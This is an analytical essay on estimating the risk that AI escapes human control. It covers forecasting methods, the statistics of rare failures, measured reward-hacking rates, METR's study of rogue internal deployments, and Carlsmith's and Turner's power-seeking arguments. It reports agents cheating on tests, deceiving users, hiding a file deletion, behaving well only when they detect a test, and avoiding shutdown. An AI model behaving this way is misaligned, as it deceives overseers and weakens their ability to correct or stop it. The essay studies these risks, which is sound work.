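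In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. Each group was in effect using a different reference class, and industrial accidents are a third.

Treating AI as a new technology gives a low starting estimate, since people stayed in control of electricity, cars and the internet. The estimate is still above zero, and it depends on which other technologies are counted. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives an event that has happened *k* times in *n* trials a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. With no disasters among 20 major technologies, the result is 1/22, or 4.5%. With none among 1,000 inventions,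 it is 0.1%. Both lists are defensible, but the results differ by a factor of about 45.

The comparison with species gives a much higher starting point. Every human species except our own has died out, so a forecaster who counts only human species would start close to certainty. The proportion is far smaller if the forecaster counts all mammals, most of which have survived the arrival of humans. However, a species can survive without being in control. Chimpanzees in a nature reserve have survived, but people decide whether the reserve stays open. The comparison also assumes that AI systems would compete with people as a new species does, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

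The risk of industrial accidents is measured as a rate, so the probability of an accident depends on how much activity there is. If a type of plant has an average of one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation and 500 such plants are running, the chance of at least one accident within ten years is about 39%. AI has no agreed unit equivalent to a year of plant operation. The unit could be a day of work by one agent, a training run or a year of a company's operation, and each choice leads to a different forecast.

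The comparisons also concern different outcomes. Industrial accidents are usually over within days or weeks, so they are most relevant to bounded losses of control, while extinctions are relevant to permanent ones. Someone who estimates 39% based on accidents may agree with someone who estimates 0.1% based on technologies, if the first is estimating the probability of a damaging incident and the second the probability that human control ends.

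Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such comparisons as a source of numbers, since none of them shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Philip Tetlock, whose book on forecasting they quote, is more optimistic about predicting events that look unique. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster wondering whether Greece would do so could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Those precedents involved governments and treaties, as the Greek case did. The precedents for AI have much less in common with AI, so a forecaster who starts from one of them should revise the estimate substantially in light of evidence about the systems themselves.

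### The number behind a refusal to give one

Governments have to decide whether to act, even without a good estimate of the probability. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them. No government can prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so officials have to choose, and their choices imply that some disasters are more likely or worse than others. If officials made no such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, including the Large Hadron Collider.

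The number implied by a decision is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose a pause in training would cost $10 billion and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 trillion. A government that rejects the pause on grounds of expected cost is acting as if the pause would lower the probability of disaster by less than one in 10,000. If officials write that figure down, other people can challenge it.

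Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of harmful incidents. Governments can adopt many such measures without agreeing on a probability. But the list also includes encouraging competition and the open release of models, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously for now. That position is reasonable for someone who thinks such an AI is unlikely to arrive soon, but it is hard to defend without some judgment of how likely that is.

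Probabilities are difficult to avoid, but the available ones aren't necessarily accurate. Often a range is enough. If a measure is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, officials don't need to know whether the figure is 1% or 10%. A very wide range is less useful. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* observes that when all anyone can say is that a probability lies between 1% and 99%, the situation is close to one in which nobody can assign a probability at all.

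### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what is on the faces. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET issue brief, Lohn (2026) argues that far more of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is epistemic than aleatoric, and that probability represents epistemic uncertainty poorly. He proposes evidence theory, which uses two numbers instead of one. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it.

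His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank.

| Measure | Calculation | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One of the six faces certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | Two of the six faces certainly have none, so 1 − 2/6 | 4/6 |
| Probability | One of the three visible faces has a star | 1/3 |

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen faces. The probability of 1/3 follows from assuming that stars are as common on these faces as on the visible ones. If each unseen face were as likely to have a star as not, the probability would be (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42%.

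For AI, Lohn proposes that each expert divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, and Plausibility is 1 − *N*. To get a probability, he ignores *I* and calculates *C*/(*C* + *N*). The table gives his examples. Its last column instead splits *I* evenly between the two outcomes.

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | *C*/(*C* + *N*) | Ignorance split evenly |
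|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.2505 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.4995 |

The first two experts would both answer "25%" in a survey. One claims to understand the risk completely, as if it were a spin of a roulette wheel, while the other has almost no evidence either way. A decision-maker should treat these answers differently. More research wouldn't change the first expert's estimate, so the choice is whether to accept a one-in-four risk. Research could completely change the second expert's estimate, which is a reason to fund it and to delay irreversible steps.

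The last two rows show how a large disagreement could arise between people who see equally little evidence for a catastrophe. Lohn constructed these rows to match the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250. Both rows have the same Belief, but the sceptic has much more evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the real groups for these figures, and their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

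Lohn's formula makes the comparison more dramatic than it has to be. With the ignorance split evenly, the same two experts differ by a factor of two. The formula is also unstable when ignorance is high. If the second expert's *N* fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would jump from 25% to 50%, though only 0.2% of the total weight had changed. The two numbers are also of little help to a government weighing a pause against the damage it might prevent, because they range from 0.001 to 0.997.

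#### When experts conflict

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts' judgments, but they cause problems when the experts disagree. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If each assigns all remaining confidence to no catastrophe and leaves none unassigned, their figures are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching parts gives 0.03 for agreement that a catastrophe will happen and 0.68 for agreement that it won't, which leaves 0.29 for conflict between the experts.

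Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what remains, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. If the experts had meant that they were ignorant about the rest, their assignments would be [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and both rules would give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The same two statements can therefore give a Belief as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.32, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers.

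Combining conflicting expert opinions in this way also means that Belief and Plausibility may no longer be lower and upper limits on the probability. Lohn acknowledges that some combinations produce paradoxes. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described a famous one, which can be adapted to AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that agents will seize control by sabotage and 1% sure that people will keep control. Another is 99% sure that people will hand over control voluntarily and 1% sure that they will keep it. People keeping control is the only outcome that both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both consider it very unlikely.

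The rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who study AI risk mostly read the same papers. Lohn offers a form of averaging for such cases. He doesn't claim that Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probability, and he notes that analysts have had less practice at estimating them. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They can ask each expert these questions without combining the answers.

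## What measured behaviour says about the risk

Testers run AI agents on thousands of tasks and record how often the agents misbehave. This gives a measured frequency for common failures, such as cheating on a task. The records are much weaker evidence about a severe loss of control, which would be rare or unprecedented.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times in a sandbox and it never tries to get out. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops below 5% once *p* is above about 3 in 10,000. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The developer therefore can't rule out a rate of 300 failures per million runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

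A failure rate of one in a million is high for a system in constant use. Over a million runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one failure per million, a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand failures.

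The same rule applies to years. If companies had used agents widely for three years without a severe loss of control, the 95% upper limit would be about one such event per year, which rules out very little. Even that limit would hold only if the rate had stayed constant while the agents became more capable.

The rarer a harm is, the less a tester can learn from a clean record. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much 520 harmless answers, the size of one well-known benchmark, should shift the odds between two possible rates of harm, one twice the other. The clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14 when the rates are 1% and 0.5% of prompts, by 23% when they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and by about 0.3% when they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms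 but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Testers can get more out of each query by estimating the probability that it produces a bad answer, instead of recording whether it did so once. Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a small test can support a forecast about a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method is a real improvement, but it assumes that people will use the model as the testers did.

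Another approach is to generate examples of a rare behaviour and study them before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour appears and then trains the model on those samples. The baseline is of little use when the behaviour is too rare to appear in the samples.

### When failures are not independent

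These limits assume that runs are independent, but copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs were 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the task. The developer would then have only about 100 independent results, and the upper limit would be 3% instead of 0.03%.

Copies can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped the spread. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of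 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Even so, a developer that tested the first model one agent at a time would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and badly misjudged how its agents behave in a team.

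Dependence between failures changes both how likely a failure is and how many agents it involves. If a fleet of agents averages one failure per million runs and the failures are independent, the chance of any failure in a million runs is 63%. If failures instead come in groups of 1,000, because the first sets off the others, that chance falls to about 0.1%, but a failure now involves a thousand agents at once. Grouped failures are worse for losing control, since people can usually contain a single misbehaving agent. The fleet would also probably have no failures on record until the first group failed.

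Tests of long tasks depend on a further assumption about how much progress an agent keeps after it fails. To set up its own servers, for instance, an agent has to pass several milestones in order. Testers often start the agent at each milestone and see whether it can pass. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones, where the agent has failed all ten attempts at each. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before the developer can no longer be confident that its chance of completing the task is below 1%. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress. An agent that has a memory, or that can leave notes for other agents as those in the July 2026 incident did, is closer to the second case.

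Even these limits are unreliable if the milestones share a hidden cause. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of passing each of two milestones on the first try, it passes both 1% of the time. If the same hidden condition, such as a flaw in the server it runs on, decides both, it passes both 10% of the time.

### Cheating rates and incident reports

Some misbehaviour is common enough to measure directly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker lists reward hacking under loss of control and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures for other models, including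 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A typical case is far from a catastrophe. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That would count as a loss of control only under the broadest definitions. Under definitions that depend on whether people can recover, even a million such cases wouldn't count, provided people could still stop the agents and repair the damage.

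The 62.8% and the 0.8% are average rates of cheating, not probabilities of losing control, so the lower figure doesn't show that the risk is small. The averages also don't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer might fix, while the second could fail anywhere.

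Such rates can also be too low. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or breaks the rules. The institute uses an AI monitor to check records of the agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. The monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. Every model it tested for cybersecurity skills tried to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

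Reports from users describe real use rather than tests, but the total number of sessions behind them is unknown. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. The rate of severe incidents would be about one in a million sessions if the reports came from 100 million sessions, and about one in 100 million if they came from 10 billion. The 3.4% is also hard to interpret, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a trivial annoyance, and they can't post about misbehaviour they never noticed.

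### Combining many tests into one score

Cheating is only one trait that might contribute to a loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, use 29 tasks to measure 13 traits, which they sort into three groups:

- Misaligned motive (*M*) covers five traits, including self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.
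- Harm-enabling capability (*C*) covers autonomy, skill at cyberattacks and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.
- Monitoring evasion (*E*) covers five traits, including deception, sabotage and situational awareness, which here means recognising the setting and any monitoring.

The overall score is *M* × *C* × *E*. The use of multiplication reflects the assumption that control is in danger only when all three factors are present. A system with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would score about 0.10. A system with no misaligned motive would score 0, however capable it was. The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

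Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failure by putting the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the agent achieved a harmful objective and an AI monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.95, because there were so few models. The correlation for individual pairs of model and scenario was 0.57, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting which situations they will fail in.

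The results also suggest that capability alone doesn't determine the risk. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two were similarly capable. The models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness and 0.21 for sabotage on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of them recognised monitoring far more readily than they acted against it.

The score is not a probability, even of failure in the simulations, since Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases although no model scored above 0.17. The validation is also not fully independent of the score, because each scenario combines traits that the score already measures. Some scenarios put the harmful objective into the agent's own instructions, so an agent that fails them may be obeying a bad order rather than pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated the framework only in simulations, since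 nobody can safely wait for a real loss of control to check it.

### Whether tests resemble real use

How useful all these figures are depends on how well the tests represent what agents do elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues examined this for 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the researchers separately rated each study's construct validity (whether it measures the property it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole of that property) and external validity (whether its result holds outside the experiment).

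A study rated "insufficient" on any of the three counted as speculative, whatever its result. A study with mostly "proceed with caution" ratings made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its result, and one with mostly "reasonable" ratings made it highly plausible or highly implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property and checked how the verdicts would change with stricter or more generous raters.

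| Property | Studies | Verdict | Stricter raters | More generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
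| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

One of the reward-hacking studies shows why the verdicts are cautious. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some models went on to rewrite the program that computed their reward. Further training did not eliminate this behaviour. But the behaviour occurred in fewer than 1% of trials, and only after training designed to encourage cheating. The two studies of autonomous replication disagree with each other.

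The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality of the evidence and the direction in which it points. It can't be converted into a probability, because the studies of a risk can be good or poor however likely the risk is. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. They leave out passive loss of control.

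The review selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. Even these studies provided only weak evidence, so the bias strengthens the review's criticism of the research. The age of the evidence matters more, because the review appeared in October 2026 but covers only models released up to mid-2025. Its conclusion about situational awareness already looks out of date, given the high scores of the newer models Huang and colleagues tested.

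No study in the review had high external validity. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can achieve it, because a fully realistic test of whether an agent would escape has to give it a real chance to escape. Yet results can depend heavily on the setting. In OpenAI's follow-up to the July incident, failure rates differed by a factor of over 100 between two sets of instructions and software. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the same problem formally. Their limits hold only if an agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, which the test results can't establish.

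#### Models that notice the test

If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, more tests can't show whether it would behave well elsewhere. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model behaves well only because it can tell when it is in a test. Such a model and a harmless one would both produce a clean record, so after a thousand clean runs, or a million, the developer should still put the chance at 10%. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion using information theory: if the model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test, all the runs together can reveal no more than that strategy does.

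Tests can still expose misbehaviour when a model recognises most of them. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the runs it believes to be real. It will misbehave in an average of one test run in 10,000, so 10,000 test runs have about a 63% chance of exposing it. But the measured rate will be a hundred times lower than the rate in runs it believes to be real.

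### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by studying agents in the settings where the agents already work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would withstand the companies' security measures.

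METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) organizes the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take. The report describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check. The agents are much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

Motive is whether agents might attempt something harmful. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

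METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. This fits the agents' weakness at stealth and strategy. Because capabilities were advancing rapidly, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

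"Plausibly" is METR's judgment about what agents could have done, with no number attached. The finding doesn't imply that any agent tried. METR distinguished starting a rogue deployment from sustaining one, a difference that a single failure rate obscures. It also put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, which supply much of the evidence in the two studies above.

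The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the release of its information, and each could redact what it had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor particularly relevant. One reader commented under the published summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is a fair worry about voluntary assessments, and it suggests that any errors of omission would tend to favour the companies.

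### From small failures to large ones

Even a perfect measurement of everyday misbehaviour would not show how often it escalates into a severe loss of control. If agents carried out a billion runs in a year and cheated in 0.8% of them, they would cheat eight million times. If each cheat had a one-in-a-billion chance of escalating, the chance of at least one severe loss of control that year would be about 0.8%. At one in ten million, it would be about 55%. Testers can measure how often agents cheat, but nobody has measured the chance that a cheat escalates.

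There is some evidence that small failures and large ones are connected. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating when the stakes are low is a warning about settings where they are higher. InternetUA reports that in an August 2026 study by Anthropic, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour. Vaid's results are more mixed. Within a single conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. Cheating again, or behaving worse in an experiment, still falls far short of escaping control.

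The chance that a cheat escalates probably differs a great deal between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would still be the safer of the two if each of its cheats were a hundred times less likely to escalate. That could happen if it were much worse at hiding what it had done or at breaking into other systems. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm, so the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

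Experience can put an upper limit on the chance that a cheat leads to a severe loss of control, but only for agents like those already in use. If agents had cheated 100 million times without a severe loss of control, and the cases were independent, the 95% upper limit would be three in 100 million per cheat. At eight million cheats a year, that limit allows a chance of up to 21% of a severe loss each year. The limit would not apply to a more capable model, because its cheats might be harder to detect and the systems it worked on might be more important.

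## Estimates from a chain of premises

Nobody has measured how often a small failure grows into a severe loss of control, so some writers list the steps that would lead to a disaster, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The best-known estimate of this kind came from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and ruin its long-term future.

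### The six premises

The argument is about AI agents that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, about as well as people do, what would happen if they gained more computing power or stopped someone from switching them off.

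| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
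| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

The running products are probabilities of different outcomes. Carlsmith's figures give a 13.5% chance of $1 trillion in damage, which would score 81 on Apollo Research's scale and so count as at least a bounded loss of control. They give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. The last premise is about whether a future without human control would be bad, not whether control would be lost. The whole chain covers active loss of control and excludes a gradual handover to obedient AI systems.

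### Capable agents and the demand for them

In 2021 the first premise was a forecast about technology that did not exist. Carlsmith relied on colleagues' projections, which were based on the human brain and on trends in machine learning, and on surveys of experts, whose answers varied greatly with the wording of the question. He argued that the difficulty of forecasting inventions decades ahead is no reason to assume a low probability, and that anything under 10% seemed to him oddly confident.

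The case for the second premise is that planning is useful. Running a company or a series of experiments means choosing actions for their likely results, and software that can't do this leaves much of the work to people. But some tasks turn out not to need planning. Self-driving cars work with little big-picture understanding, and Carlsmith admits that people have often been wrong about which human abilities a machine will need. A firm could also replace its chief executive with several narrow programs, one to propose plans, one to predict earnings and one to check whether a plan is legal. Carlsmith replies that the programs together would still be a planning system, and that competition would gradually remove the humans supervising it because they would be slower than the software.

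Events have largely settled both questions. Carlsmith thought that the systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2026 companies were competing to sell agents, and the agents in the July incident had pursued a joint plan for days. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI's models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Some doubt remains about the abilities that matter most for gaining power, because METR found the agents of early 2026 weak at strategy and stealth, though developers have until 2070 to close that gap.

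If the first premise rises from 65% to 95% and nothing else changes, the product is 7.5%. Raising the second to 95% as well gives 8.9%. Even certainty about both gives only 9.9%, so Carlsmith's revision to more than 10% in May 2022 probably reflects greater worry about the later steps too.

These calculations keep the last four figures unchanged, which is questionable. Carlsmith meant those figures for a world in which APS systems arrive at some point before 2070. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had decades less to learn how to align them, and there will be decades more for something to go wrong before 2070.

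### Why an agent might seek power

Much of the case for the third premise depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system is supposed to send electricity to two towns, but its objective is flawed and in certain storms it supplies only town A. That is harmful but doesn't threaten humanity. A version that looked for better ways to supply town A would be more worrying. It could supply the town more reliably if engineers couldn't switch it off or correct its objective, and if it had more computing power and power stations. All of this would also help a system that favoured town B.

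The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training gives some agent an objective that its developers did not intend.
2. Whatever that objective is, the agent can almost always achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the objective unchanged and gaining resources.
3. An agent that plans and has strategic awareness can recognise this.
4. So it will tend to do these things, unless its other objectives or its circumstances make them unattractive.
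5. People want the same resources, and want to be able to correct the agent, so it comes into conflict with them.

Some experimental evidence supports the second step. When OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek, the agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although the only rewards were for hiding and finding. However, the simulated world was small, and OpenAI was not trying to discourage such behaviour.

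The fourth step is easier to doubt. Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker point out that plenty of intelligent people have no wish to conquer anything. Carlsmith replies that people are constrained by laws, moral scruples and others of similar ability, and that more would seek wealth or power if it were easy to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He takes more seriously the possibility that training could produce agents that never consider seizing power, since developers can select against power-seeking in a way that evolution did not. But he thinks this may be difficult, because such an agent would have to keep ignoring a useful option that it could easily understand.

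#### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They use a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, by a factor *γ* (between 0 and 1) per step. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the largest possible total. They define the power of a state *s* as

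POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state and *V*\* is the best total the agent can collect from there on. E means an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is therefore the average ability to achieve a range of goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

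Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues then ask which behaviour is optimal under most reward functions. Suppose an agent wants the highest long-run average reward and can end up in any of four final states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other 18. The general theorem is that one choice tends to be optimal over another if it leads to all the same possibilities, apart from a relabelling of the states, and to additional ones. Shutdown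 usually leads to no other states, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions.

The theorem does not cover taking power from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), speculates that such agents would seek nearly all available resources, but acknowledges that there is no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers others. It also notes that trained systems are rarely optimal, even when they outperform humans. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes later work by Krakovna and Kramár that extends the analysis, under further assumptions, to goals an agent learns in training. It adds that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward, and it leaves open whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable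 at all.

#### Thorstad's criticism

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the fear of a takeover. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

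His first objection is that the theorems concern the wrong thing, because an agent might avoid shutdown, or seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense, for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

He also shows that the results depend on how the model represents shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the example with four final states, splitting shutdown into ten Dreamland states would make one of them the best outcome in 10 of every 13 cases. If real agents would behave this way, designers could easily remove the danger. If they would instead treat all the Dreamland states alike, counting states doesn't predict what they will do.

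Finally, the number of reward functions that favour an action is different from the chance that training produces one of them. For example, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he nearly became one.

This criticism of the theorems succeeds. The 18 cases out of 24 do not mean that a trained agent has a 75% chance of resisting shutdown, and such a figure does not belong among the probabilities multiplied in Carlsmith's chain. But Carlsmith's informal argument starts with an agent whose objectives have already gone wrong. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has scruples, and the third premise is partly about whether an agent would have scruples and act on them.

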